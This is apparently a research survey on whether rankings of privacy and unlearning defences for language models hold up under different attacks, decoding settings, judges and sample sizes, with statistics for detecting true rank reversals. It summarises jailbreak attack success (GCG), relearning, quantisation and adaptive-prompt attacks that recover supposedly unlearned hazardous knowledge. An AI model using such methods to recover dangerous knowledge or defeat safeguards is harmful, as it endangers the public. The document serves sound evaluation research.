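A weak attack can make two defences look tied when one is much safer. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) tested models trained on genetic data with $\varepsilon=10$ and $\varepsilon=200$. At a 1% false positive rate, the LiRA attack found no members under either setting. An attack that combined several signals also found none at $\varepsilon=10$, but found 30.8% of members at $\varepsilon=200$. A tester who used only LiRA might have chosen $\varepsilon=200$, the weaker protection, to gain accuracy. The test had 116 records, so the exact percentage is uncertain.

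Comparisons also go wrong when only one defence is tested against an adapted attack. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) studies leaks from tokenizers, the components that split text into tokens. Removing the most revealing tokens cut a fixed attack's AUC to 0.548, but an adapted attack reached 0.694. Heavy pruning of rare tokens held adapted attacks to about 0.591, but removed roughly 115,000 tokens. Comparing the first defence's fixed-attack score with the second's adapted-attack score would rank them the wrong way round.

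Some defences still work when the most exposed people are measured. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) tests a defence that hides a vulnerable image among eight near-duplicates. On 24 highly exposed images, a version of LiRA adapted to the defence found barely more than the 1% of members expected by chance. Near-duplicates exposed people under SELENA, so they can help or hurt privacy depending on the defence.

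### Privacy in retrieval systems

A system that looks up private documents can reveal which documents it holds, even if the model was never trained on them. *Safeguarding Privacy of Retrieval Data against Membership Inference Attacks* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence called Mirabel, which hides a document when a query is suspiciously similar to it and to no other. The paper compares Mirabel with DP-RAG, which adds noise as the model writes its answer.

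The table gives the largest difference, at any threshold, between the share of members and the share of non-members that the attack flags, averaged over three document collections. Zero means the attacker learns nothing.

| Attack | No defence | DP-RAG | Mirabel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete the second half of a document | 0.252 | 0.055 | 0.046 |
| Fill in masked words | 0.731 | 0.039 | 0.174 |
| Answer questions about the document | 0.710 | 0.199 | 0.118 |

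DP-RAG is clearly better than Mirabel against the masked-word attack, with better scores on all three collections. Mirabel is better on average against the question attack, but only because of one collection, where it scores 0.081 and DP-RAG scores 0.418. DP-RAG is slightly ahead on the other two. Choi and colleagues also report attack accuracy, which favours Mirabel on all three collections, but two of their tables give different accuracy figures for DP-RAG, so this measure is less reliable.

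Usefulness would probably matter more than the privacy ranking in a choice between Mirabel and DP-RAG. With five retrieved documents per question, the system answered 73% of one set of trivia questions correctly without a defence, 70% with Mirabel and 25.5% with DP-RAG.

Choi and colleagues did not measure either defence at a low false positive rate, so their results don't show which one better protects the most exposed documents. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends reporting that rate and notes that standard benchmarks for these attacks are still limited.

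## Do unlearning methods keep their order under other tests?

Unlearning methods mostly keep the same ranking when testers sample more answers, even though nearly all of them leak far more information. The ranking changes when testers use a different goal, for example behaving like a model that never saw the data instead of revealing as little as possible. Attacks that retrain an unlearned model can also change the ranking, but few published comparisons give enough figures to count the reversals.

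### Three ways to make a model forget

The main methods all start from a trained model and two collections of text: a forget set, whose influence the developer wants to remove, and a retain set, whose influence should stay.

Gradient difference (GradDiff) runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set. Training normally raises the probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ that the model gives to answer $y$ after question $x$. GradDiff lowers it for the forget set ($f$) and keeps raising it for the retain set ($r$), by minimising

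$$\log \pi(y_f\mid x_f) - \lambda \log \pi(y_r\mid x_r)$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on retention. The first term has no lower limit, so training can go on pushing until the model writes nonsense.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) eases off as it succeeds. It compares the current probability of a forget-set answer with the original model's and minimises

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right),\qquad r=\frac{\pi(y_f\mid x_f)}{\pi_0(y_f\mid x_f)}$$

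usually with a retain term added. This pushes each answer down as GradDiff does, but with the push multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. At the start $r=1$ and the multiplier is 1. With $\beta=0.5$, it drops to 0.18 once the answer is a hundred times less likely than it was. A variant called SimNPO drops the comparison with the original model and adjusts for the length of the answer.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the model's internal activations instead of its answers. It pushes the activations for forget-set text towards a fixed random direction and keeps those for retain-set text unchanged.

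The reference for all of them is a model retrained from scratch without the forget set, because that model never saw the data. Developers can't afford this for large models, as Lizzo and Heck note in *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), but researchers can on a small benchmark. TOFU, for example, has 4,000 questions about 200 invented authors. To test whether a model has forgotten 20 of these authors, researchers compare it with a second model trained on the other 180.

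The retrained model still answers some questions about the 20 correctly, because it can guess. A yes-or-no question gives it an even chance.

### The worst of k answers

Reisizadeh and colleagues designed leak@k to measure what an unlearned model reveals to someone who keeps asking. If $S_1,\dots,S_k$ are the leakage scores of $k$ independent answers to one question, from 0 (nothing revealed) to 1, then

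$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(S_1,\dots,S_k)\right]$$

and the tester averages this over the questions. When every score is 0 or 1, this is the per-goal attack success rate with $k$ attempts, and the unbiased estimator described earlier applies. When scores can be partial, two answers that score 0.3 and 0.8 count as 0.8.

They drew 200 answers to each question on three benchmarks, with temperature and top-p each ranging from 0 to 1:

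| Benchmark | What the model should forget | Model | Main leakage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 20 invented authors | Llama 3.2 1B | Whether the answer implies the true one |
| MUSE-News | BBC news articles | Llama 2 7B | Overlap with the words of the true answer |
| WMDP | Biology useful for making weapons | Zephyr 7B | Multiple-choice accuracy |

Top-p affected leakage more than temperature did. On TOFU, leakage hardly rose with $k$ at a top-p of 0.2, even at temperature 1, but it rose clearly at a top-p of 1 and a temperature of 0.2. A single unlikely token can be enough to start a leak. One unlearned model was supposed to have forgotten that a driving test in Northern Ireland costs £45.50. After "£" it gave the digit 4 a probability of 18%, but once it had written the 4, it gave the next digit, 5, a probability of 64%.

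On WMDP they compared only RMU and NPO. RMU's score rose with $k$, while NPO's stayed at 26%, about what guessing among four options would give. NPO therefore leaked less at any $k$, but it had damaged the model. When the questions included a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the NPO model chose it more than 90% of the time, and its free-form answers were gibberish.

### One crossing on TOFU and one on MUSE

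Reisizadeh and colleagues report that the ranking of methods stays the same on almost all benchmarks as temperature, top-p and $k$ change, and that it matches the ranking under greedy decoding. In their average scores on TOFU, for example, the six unlearning methods rank in the same order under greedy decoding and under sampling with temperature and top-p both at 1.

The full leakage curves contain an exception. These are some of the published values of leak@k on TOFU, again with temperature and top-p at 1:

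| Method | k = 1 | k = 64 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.029 | 0.041 |
| PMC | 0.010 | 0.123 | 0.149 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.480 | 0.602 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.496 | 0.552 |
| *Retrained model* | *0.169* | *0.565* | *0.622* |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.692 | 0.745 |
| NPO+ENT | 0.246 | 0.712 | 0.764 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.786 | 0.835 |

BLUR-NPO is a version of NPO that ranks forgetting and retaining by priority instead of adding the two objectives together. LoUK, which trains only a small number of weights, leaks less than half as much as BLUR-NPO when one answer is sampled, but more when 128 are. By a count from the published table, this is the only one of 21 pairs of methods (5%) whose order reverses between $k=1$ and $k=128$.

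The gap of 0.05 at $k=128$ equals about 20 of the 400 questions. Drawing new answers would probably not close it, because the estimate at $k=128$ had a standard deviation of only 0.007 across 25 repeats with one method. A different set of questions or another training run might close it.

On MUSE-News, one of the ten pairs of methods changes order as $k$ increases, and this changes which method ranks first. BLUR-NPO leaks least at $k=1$, with a score of 0.12 against 0.15 for RULE-NPO. RULE-NPO leaks less at $k=2$, with 0.22 against 0.28, and at $k=128$, with 0.68 against 0.79. Because the test has only 100 questions, BLUR-NPO's lead at $k=1$ is weak evidence that it is better even there.

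RULE is Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, and its training resembles the test. It repeatedly samples answers from the model and adds those that leak to the forget set. It finds the leaks with the same kind of score that later measures success, so its advantage might be smaller under a different kind of score.

### A fitted curve that misses the crossing

To summarise each method, Reisizadeh and colleagues fit the same kind of curve that Feng and colleagues use for forecasts, starting from $k=1$ and with $g$ in place of $\alpha$:

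$$L_k = 1-(1-L_1)\,k^{-g}$$

$L_k$ is leak@k, and a smaller $g$ means slower growth. The fitted $g$ is 0.141 for LoUK and 0.135 for BLUR-NPO, so the earlier formula for the crossing budget gives

$$k^* = \left(\frac{1-0.049}{1-0.109}\right)^{1/(0.141-0.135)} \approx 52{,}000$$

The real curves crossed between $k=64$ and $k=128$. Rounding has some effect, since slopes recomputed from the table with more digits give a crossing at about 21,000, but both estimates are hundreds of times too high. At $k=128$ the fitted curves still put LoUK ahead, with 0.52 against 0.54.

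The curve fails because it assumes a constant $g$, and LoUK's is not constant. Calculating $g$ from neighbouring columns of the published table gives LoUK about 0.05 between one and two answers and 0.39 between 64 and 128. BLUR-NPO's rises only from 0.10 to 0.17. A single $g$ averages over this change, so someone who read only $L_1$ and $g$ would conclude that LoUK was better at any number of answers a real attacker could collect.

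### Less leakage, or the same leakage as a retrained model?

The table ranks methods by how little they leak. Three of the methods leak less than the retrained model at $k=1$, and a fourth, BLUR-NPO, does too. If the goal is a model that behaves as though it never saw the data, these methods have overshot. The next table, computed from the same published figures, gives the distance between each method's leakage and the retrained model's:

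| Method | Distance at k = 1 | Distance at k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.037 | 0.123 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.060 | 0.070 |
| NPO+ENT | 0.077 | 0.142 |
| GradDiff | 0.092 | 0.213 |
| LoUK | 0.120 | 0.020 |
| PMC | 0.159 | 0.473 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.168 | 0.581 |

RULE-GradDiff drops from first place to last. Ranking by distance reverses 16 of the 21 pairs (76%) at $k=1$ and 12 (57%) at $k=128$. The ranking by distance also depends more on the budget, and five pairs change order between $k=1$ and $k=128$.

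The choice of decoder can change whether a method seems to have forgotten too little or too much compared with a retrained model. Under greedy decoding, BLUR-NPO revealed the answer to 9.5% of the questions and the retrained model to 8.3%, so BLUR-NPO seemed to have forgotten slightly too little. Under sampling, the average rates were 11.1% and 16.8%, so it seemed to have forgotten too much. The unlearning methods kept the same order under both decoders.

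Which ranking is right depends on why the developer wants the model to forget. If a person has asked a company to delete their data, closeness to the retrained model is the better goal. Guessing would answer half of all yes-or-no questions about that person correctly, so if a model gets every one wrong, an observer can tell that it was specially trained on the subject. For instructions on making a pathogen, less leakage is better, as long as the model keeps its other abilities. A retrained model that could still work out the instructions would be dangerous even though it had never read them.

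Even for deletion requests, a small distance from the retrained model at one budget is weak evidence. LoUK comes within 0.02 of the retrained model at $k=128$, but over the last doubling of $k$ its leakage grew by 0.12, compared with 0.06 for the retrained model. LoUK's curve starts far below the retrained model's and is about to pass it. A better test would compare the whole curves question by question, since two models can have the same average and leak different answers. Hayes and colleagues' per-example attack, discussed with privacy defences, is one way to look for such differences.

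### Which scores can tell whether a model has forgotten?

Before comparing unlearning methods, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested 12 scores used to evaluate them on TOFU in *OpenUnlearning*, using more than 450 models based on Llama 3.2 1B.

A faithful score separates models that have the knowledge from models that don't. The test for this used 30 models trained on data that included the forget set, sometimes reworded or rewritten as biographies, and 30 trained on data without it. Each score was then evaluated by its area under the curve (AUC). If a robust score indicates that a model has forgotten, it doesn't jump when the model is compressed. It also shouldn't recover faster than a retrained model's score when both models train on the forget set.

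Extraction strength, which measures how much of the true answer the tester must supply before the model completes the rest exactly, ranked first overall. Truth ratio, which compares the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect answer, was the most faithful (AUC 0.95) but much less robust, as were membership inference scores. ROUGE, which counts overlapping words, had an AUC of only 0.79, partly because a wrong answer can repeat most of the words in the question.

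Dorna and colleagues then compared eight methods on forgetting, privacy and utility. They combined the scores with a harmonic mean, which is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals, so one score near zero makes the combined score close to zero. The privacy score measures how closely the results of membership inference attacks match those for the retrained model.

| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | All three combined | Without privacy |
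|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

GradDiff ranks last when privacy is included and first when it is left out. Both rankings use the same models and individual scores, yet 19 of the 28 pairs (68%) reverse, and three more tie when privacy is included. A few of the reversals involve differences of only 0.01, but GradDiff's fall is larger. Its unlearning was so aggressive that an attacker could easily distinguish the resulting model from one never trained on the data.

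When the score leaves out privacy, the retrained model ranks behind six of the eight methods that are supposed to imitate it. It scores 0.31 for forgetting and 0.99 for utility, which the same formula combines into 0.47. (The published table lists 0.58, which is its score with privacy included.) This ranking is therefore useful only if the developer wants something other than a close match to the retrained model.

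Tuning may have made the reversal larger. Dorna and colleagues tried 27 settings for each method and kept the one with the best combination of forgetting and utility. They left privacy out of this choice because measuring it requires a retrained model, which a real developer would not have. Leaving it out favours settings that forget too much. A later study, *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026), used the same TOFU task and type of model but included privacy when choosing settings. AltPO ranked first, with a privacy score of 0.95 compared with 0.06 in the earlier study, while UNDIAL fell to seventh. The two studies also differ in other ways, so tuning is the most likely explanation but not a certain one.

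### Looking for the knowledge inside the model

A model can stop giving an answer without losing the information behind it. Lee and colleagues look for that information with activation patching, which copies activations from one model into another while it runs.

They use three models: the retrained model, the unlearned model and the full model, which can still give the answer. First they run the full model on a question and its true answer, and record the log-probability it gives to the key words. Then they replace its activations at one layer with the retrained model's and measure the drop in log-probability, $\Delta_{\text{ret}}$. If this drop is large, the full model stores something at that layer that the retrained model lacks. They repeat the procedure with the unlearned model's activations to get a second drop, $\Delta_{\text{unl}}$. If unlearning erased the knowledge, the two drops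 should be about equal.

The Unlearning Depth Score averages the ratio over the layers that store the knowledge, with more weight on layers where the first drop is larger:

$$\text{UDS} = \frac{\sum_l \Delta_{\text{ret},l}\;\text{clip}\!\left(\Delta_{\text{unl},l}/\Delta_{\text{ret},l},\,0,\,1\right)}{\sum_l \Delta_{\text{ret},l}}$$

The clip function keeps each ratio between 0 and 1, where 0 means the knowledge is intact and 1 means it is as absent as in the retrained model. For one question with the answer "historical fiction", an IdkDPO model had drops of 1.30 and 0.30 at layer 13, so unlearning had erased about 23% of what that layer stored. The score over all layers was 0.21. An older technique, meant to read the answer directly from the activations, gave 0.80 for the same question because unlearning had changed how the model stored the answer but had not removed it.

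This score was the most faithful (AUC 0.971) and the most robust of 20 tested on 150 unlearned models. Lee and colleagues changed the definition of robustness to penalise a score for falling after compression as well as for rising. Extraction strength stayed first among the 12 scores that Dorna and colleagues had tested, but truth ratio fell from third to ninth, so rankings of tests, like rankings of methods, depend on how they are scored.

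Adding the new score to the privacy measure barely changed the order of the methods. Only one of 28 pairs reversed. NPO fell from 0.752 to 0.710 and SimNPO from 0.733 to 0.722, which put SimNPO ahead. The two were less than 0.02 apart both before and after the change, and Lee and colleagues don't claim that SimNPO is the better method. They also found that taking the new score into account when choosing NPO's settings raises its depth score by 0.199, from 0.619 to about 0.82, above SimNPO's 0.739, which might return NPO to second place.

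The score can't detect overshooting, because it is capped at 1. Developers without a retrained model can drop the first stage and average $\Delta_{\text{unl}}$ alone. This gives almost the same ranking (a rank correlation of 0.994) but no fixed scale.

### Forgetting the sentence but not the fact

NPO can make a particular sentence less likely without removing the fact it states. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this spurious unlearning in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*. They trained a model to forget that an invented author "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". Afterwards the model answered, "She mainly writes in English." The answer's ROUGE score had fallen from 1.00 to 0.20, which would suggest that the unlearning had worked.

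This happens because probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose a model gives 60% to the exact sentence, 30% to paraphrases of it and 10% to everything else. If unlearning cuts the exact sentence to 1% and the rest grow in proportion, the paraphrases rise to 74%. The chance of revealing the fact falls only from 90% to 75%. Li and colleagues tracked these probabilities during training and found that NPO kept moving probability to likely paraphrases. Gradient ascent, which is GradDiff without the retain term, did so at first but then broke the model, which answered one question by repeating the word "always".

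That answer scored zero on all three standard scores Li and colleagues used, which counts as better than NPO's answer about English. Ranking by those scores would put the broken model first, although neither model had done what a developer would want. They therefore had a language model rate the answers for fluency as well as similarity to the original.

A judge's ranking of unlearning methods can differ from one study to the next. In *BLADE* (2026), a judge scored leakage on TOFU at 1.23 for NPO and 1.73 for BLUR-NPO (lower is better). Reisizadeh and colleagues had found that BLUR-NPO leaked less than NPO at every budget. The BLADE test used a larger model and targeted 1% of the data for forgetting instead of 10%, so the judge may not be the reason for the difference.

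Li and colleagues' results show how much those two choices can matter. They tested seven methods on three sizes of Llama model and three sizes of forget set. Their new method, BS-S, had the best combined score for forgetting and utility in all nine settings, but RMU's rank varied widely. When the models had to forget 1% of the data, RMU came last of the seven on the 3-billion-parameter model and second on the 8-billion-parameter one.

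### Teaching the model again

In a relearning attack, someone fine-tunes the unlearned model and checks whether the forgotten knowledge returns. This is a realistic threat when a developer publishes the weights. A good test fine-tunes the model on part of the forget set and uses the rest for questions, as *Erase or Hide?* (2025) does, so that the attack doesn't teach the model the answers.

Researchers often report how far accuracy rises during the attack, but that figure can rank methods the wrong way round. With invented numbers:

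| | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after the attack | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| Method B | 45% | 55% | 10 points |

The attacker ends up with higher accuracy from B, even though B looks more resistant because its accuracy rose less. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) recommends comparing accuracy after the attack for this reason. It also compares versions of a method that start from nearly the same accuracy. Adding MCU, which the paper proposes, gave lower accuracy after the attack on both datasets, so the advantage did not come from different starting points.

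*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) shows the same problem in practice. It reports attacks on 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, tested on WMDP. Accuracy rose by 27 points for RMU and 30 for its variant Adaptive-RMU. It rose little for models that unlearning had hardly changed, which had little to recover, and for models that unlearning had wrecked. Ranking by smallest rise would therefore favour these last two kinds of model, though neither is a good choice.

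The type of fine-tuning can also change which methods do best. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 12 methods on WMDP. Methods like NPO generally held up better when an attacker fine-tuned the model on part of the forget set, while methods like RMU held up better when someone fine-tuned it on an unrelated task. A malicious user would choose the first kind of fine-tuning, but an ordinary customer adapting the model to their own work would do the second and might restore the dangerous knowledge by accident. Fan and colleagues also found that resistance to jailbreak prompts is more closely related to resistance to fine-tuning on the forget set.

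The order held in another paper's tests. *RepSelect* (2026) tested its method on the biology questions in WMDP and allowed the unlearning to disrupt the model's other abilities by different amounts. Its method resisted relearning best at every level. For every method tested, fine-tuning on the forgotten subject was at least as strong an attack as compressing the weights or fine-tuning on other text, so a tester who wants the worst case could start with that attack.

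### Compression and adaptive prompts

Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. It can undo unlearning because the changes to the weights are often small enough for rounding to remove. In *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026), 4-bit compression generally brought back more of the forgotten material than 8-bit. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) found no such effect for its own method, JensUn, which scored 0% on the forgotten facts at both settings. It did not report the same test for rival methods, so the result does not show whether compression changes the ranking. When the same paper took a model that had unlearned with NPO+SAM, a method designed to resist relearning, and fine-tuned it on harmless facts, accuracy on the forgotten material rose back to 58%.

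Prompts can recover knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove, without access to the model's weights. *REBEL* (2026) uses a program that repeatedly revises its questions based on the model's answers. It concludes that neither the standard scores nor relearning tests reliably rank methods by how much knowledge such prompts recover.

The standard scores don't agree with one another either. These are REBEL's figures for three methods on TOFU, where higher means more forgetting:

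| Method | By word overlap | By probability of the true answer | By extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| IdkNLL | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| IdkDPO | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| AltPO | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

IdkNLL ranks first by word overlap and last by the other two tests. It trains the model to reply "I don't know", which shares almost no words with the true answer, but the model still assigns the true answer a fairly high probability. Activation patching results are consistent with the two last-place rankings. On one IdkNLL model, Lee and colleagues found an average depth score of 0.62 for yes-or-no questions and less than 0.05 for every other kind, including questions about names, book titles and biographical details.

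## How often do rankings really reverse, and how often is it noise?

In studies that report every pair of interventions, about 5% to 76% of pairs change order, depending on what differs between the two tests. Some of these reversals are noise. Many safety tests use a few hundred prompts or fewer, so chance alone can swap two interventions with similar scores.

### Three models in every possible order

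*SafetyRepro* (May 2026) is the most systematic search for reversals. It covers three open models (Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Yi 1.5 9B) and five benchmarks. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, BBQ and CrowS-Pairs test for social bias, ToxiGen covers implicit hate speech, and XSTest checks whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

The researchers varied four test conditions: the wording of the instructions (four versions), the decoding (greedy, or sampling at temperature 0.3 or 0.7), the number of worked examples in the prompt (none, three or five), and the scoring method. One scoring method uses the answer the model writes. The other compares the probabilities the model assigns to a fixed list of answers, and it makes sense only with greedy decoding. That leaves 36 settings with written answers and 12 with probabilities, or 48 in all. CrowS-Pairs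 allows only probability scoring, so it has just 12 settings. Across all models and benchmarks, there are 612 scores.

For models A and B, let $N_+$ be the number of settings in which A scores higher, $N_-$ the number in which B does, and $|C|$ the total number of settings. The flip rate is

$$\frac{\min(N_+,\,N_-)}{|C|}$$

The flip rate is the share of settings won by the intervention that wins less often, so it can't exceed 50%. If A wins in 8 of 12 settings, B wins in 3 and they tie in 1, the flip rate is 3/12, or 25%. Unlike the pairwise inversion rate, it counts settings instead of pairs.

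The table shows the highest flip rate among the three pairs of models and how many of the six possible rankings of the three models occur. The core settings leave out the two least standard choices, a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning and a temperature of 0.7.

| Benchmark | Highest flip rate | Orders found | Highest flip rate, core | Orders found, core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 47.9% | 5 | 40.7% | 4 |
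| BBQ | 43.8% | 4 | 40.7% | 3 |
| ToxiGen | 35.4% | 5 | 44.4% | 4 |
| XSTest | 29.2% | 6 | 33.3% | 5 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 25.0% | 3 | 0% | 2 |

On XSTest, a tester could get any of the six possible rankings of the three models by choosing the right setting, and could still get five of them using only the core settings.

TruthfulQA is the only benchmark where the model explains more of the variation in scores than the settings do, 25% against 19%. On ToxiGen, the model explains 2% and the settings 27%. This analysis covers only written answers and excludes CrowS-Pairs. Yet TruthfulQA also has the highest flip rate. This is possible because a setting that shifts every model's score equally adds variation without changing the order. On TruthfulQA, the scoring method seems to affect the models differently. All 12 settings that compare probabilities gave the same order, while the 36 with written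 answers gave four different orders.

These results compare small models compressed to 4 bits, not interventions, and none of the benchmarks involves jailbreaks. The researchers fixed the settings before seeing the results but chose them by hand, so the 48% flip rate shows only that flips exist, not that 48% of published comparisons would reverse. A win by one question out of 295 also counts the same as a win by fifty.

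Rankings were more stable in two smaller checks. On three random subsets of TruthfulQA, each with 80% of the questions, the models kept their order in all four settings tested, apart from one tie. The subset result is weak evidence because the subsets share most of their questions. Switching from 4-bit to 16-bit models left 17 of 18 rankings unchanged.

Larger models from the Qwen and Yi families had much steadier scores on XSTest. Across four settings, the range of scores shrank from 34.6 points to 6.8 for Qwen and from 13.9 to 2.0 for Yi. On TruthfulQA, the range grew with model size in both families. Steadier scores don't guarantee a steadier ranking, since large models may also score closer together.

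### How chance swaps two interventions

Suppose a tester runs two interventions on $n$ prompts each and measures attack success rates of $p_A$ and $p_B$. The standard error of the difference is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)}{n}}$$

and the 95% interval is about 1.96 standard errors either way. With 50 prompts and both rates near 30%, the standard error is 9.2 points and the interval is ±18 points. If the two interventions tie, either one could really be 18 points safer.

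Now suppose that A is truly safer by 5 points under two conditions, with a rate of 27.5% against 32.5% for B. Nothing reverses, but the measured order can still differ between the two tests:

| Prompts per test | 95% interval for the difference | Chance that the two tests disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±18 points | 41% |
| 100 | ±13 points | 34% |
| 300 | ±7 points | 16% |
| 1,000 | ±4 points | 1.4% |

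The last column ignores ties and assumes fresh prompts for each test. With 50 prompts, a false reversal is almost as likely as it would be if A and B were equally safe.

Testers can narrow the interval without adding prompts by testing both interventions on the same prompts and comparing the results prompt by prompt. Prompts where both fail or both hold don't affect the difference. If A and B each fail on 15 of 50 prompts and share 11 of those failures, they disagree on only 8 prompts. When the two rates are equal, the standard error is the square root of the number of disagreements divided by $n$. Here it is $\sqrt{8}/50$, or 5.7 points, which gives an interval of ±11 points instead of ±18. The gain depends on how often the interventions fail on the same prompts, so readers can't calculate it if a paper reports only the two success rates.

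### Errors that more prompts won't remove

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that noise sometimes makes it impossible to compare attacks and defences fairly. One reason they give is small sample size. Commonly used sets of harmful prompts mostly contain 100 to 500 prompts, and researchers often test on only some of them, in one case 40. If 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the 95% interval for the true success rate is 42% to 58%.

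Other errors don't shrink when a tester uses more prompts. Beyer and colleagues ran the GCG attack against Llama 3.1 8B in several reasonable ways, changing details such as the template that marks where the user's message begins. The attack success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, although with 100 prompts some of that spread could be chance. Leaving out the system prompt lowered the rate to 47%. On Llama 2, an attack program that didn't account for an invisible space at the start of each answer succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 91% for one that did.

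Differences or errors in testing software can create a ranking when a developer copies a rival's score from another paper. *SafetyRepro* ran one model through three popular packages with nominally the same settings, and the model scored 46%, 62% and 68% on TruthfulQA because each package scored the answers differently. *SafetyRepro*'s own program at first cut off the ends of long prompts, sometimes including the question. Fixing that and seven other faults changed one score by 51 points.

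Judges make errors that vary from model to model. Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges on about 5.3 million answers from ten attacks on 25 models. The attack success rates measured by the two judges differed by up to 25 points for particular attacks and up to 24 for particular models. Differences that vary this much could change how defences rank, but without human labels the comparison can't show which judge was more accurate.

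Beyer and colleagues also re-examined a comparison in which OpenAI's o1 appeared safer than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to an automated judge, o1 resisted 87.5% of 313 jailbreak prompts and Claude 78.9%, a difference that would rarely arise by chance ($p = 0.004$). With human labels, the rates were 92% and 90% ($p = 0.38$). o1 still ranked first, but most of its lead had come from the automated judge. They estimated the automated scores from a published chart and treated the two sets of answers as unrelated samples, even though both models received the same prompts. A paired test might have found stronger evidence for o1. They accept the original conclusion because OpenAI also had larger internal tests.

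### Evidence in both directions

Medical researchers face the same problem when a treatment seems to help one group of patients and harm another. The statistician Richard Peto called this a qualitative interaction. In a quantitative interaction, the size of the benefit varies between groups but the better treatment stays the same. Peto considered qualitative interactions much less likely than quantitative ones (Bayman, Chaloner and Cowles, 2014, *Detecting Qualitative Interaction*). A rank reversal between safety interventions is a qualitative interaction with test conditions in place of patient groups.

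Showing a real reversal requires evidence that A is better under one condition and that B is better under another. A difference that is significant under only one of the conditions is not enough. *Introduction to Trial‐Level Subgroup Analysis* warns against this reasoning, because the two differences may be the same size and one may have a larger error. Unequal differences are not enough either, since they could be a level shift.

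Gail and Simon published a test for this in 1985. It starts from the assumption that there is no reversal, so that one intervention is at least as good under every condition. Let $d_i$ be the measured difference under condition $i$ and $s_i$ its standard error. The test adds up the evidence for each direction separately and keeps the smaller total:

$$Q^+=\sum_{d_i>0}\left(\frac{d_i}{s_i}\right)^2,\qquad Q^-=\sum_{d_i<0}\left(\frac{d_i}{s_i}\right)^2,\qquad Q=\min(Q^+,\,Q^-)$$

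Suppose A's attack success rate is 12 points lower than B's under greedy decoding (standard error 4) and 8 points higher under sampling (standard error 5). A looks safer under greedy decoding, and B looks safer under sampling. The two totals are $(-12/4)^2 = 9$ and $(8/5)^2 = 2.56$, and the smaller is $Q = 2.56$.

SAS's *The FREQ Procedure* gives the p-value for two conditions as half the probability that a chi-square variable with one degree of freedom exceeds $Q$. For a test at the 5% level, $Q$ must therefore exceed the value that such a variable exceeds 10% of the time, which is 2.706 in LibreTexts' *Table of Chi-square critical values*. Here $Q$ is 2.56 ($p = 0.055$), so the reversal is not established. With two conditions, this test is equivalent to requiring that the differences have opposite signs and that each be more than 1.645 standard errors from zero, but the second is only 1.6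 standard errors from zero.

The margin clearly changed, though, by 20 points with a standard error of $\sqrt{4^2+5^2} = 6.4$. A change that large would happen by chance about 0.2% of the time. The tester can report that A's lead under greedy decoding does not fully carry over to sampling, but not that B is safer under sampling.

A brain surgery trial described by Bayman and colleagues gave a similar result. Surgeons cooled some of the 1,001 patients during an operation on a burst aneurysm. Among men, 69% recovered well with cooling and 57% without it, while among women, 64% did with cooling and 66% without. The effect differed between men and women ($p = 0.03$), but the Gail–Simon test gave a p-value above 0.2 because the two-point difference among women could easily be chance. Counting only differences of about 10 points as meaningful, Bayman and colleagues put the probability that cooling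 helps one sex and harms the other at practically zero. Safety testers could likewise decide beforehand how large a gap must be to affect their choice.

Whether a reversal passes the test can depend on the metric. Boos, Brownie and Zhang (1996), in *Estimating the Magnitude of Interaction*, list results from a trial with four patient groups, measured in two ways. Using the share of patients free of disease after three years, the test gives a p-value of about 0.09. Using relative hazards, which also take account of when each event happened, it gives about 0.03. (The formula is longer for four groups, but Held, in *Test for qualitative interaction by Gail and Simon*, provides short code for it.)

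### When the test misses a real reversal

A real reversal can fail the test. If the true differences in the decoding example were exactly −12 and +8, the test would detect the reversal only about 44% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about two and a half times as many prompts. Boos and colleagues consider a medical trial that has ten groups and is large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting the average benefit. If the treatment does as much harm in two of the groups as it does good on average, the test will find the reversal at most 35% of the time. They warn that researchers may wrongly dismiss variation that matters.

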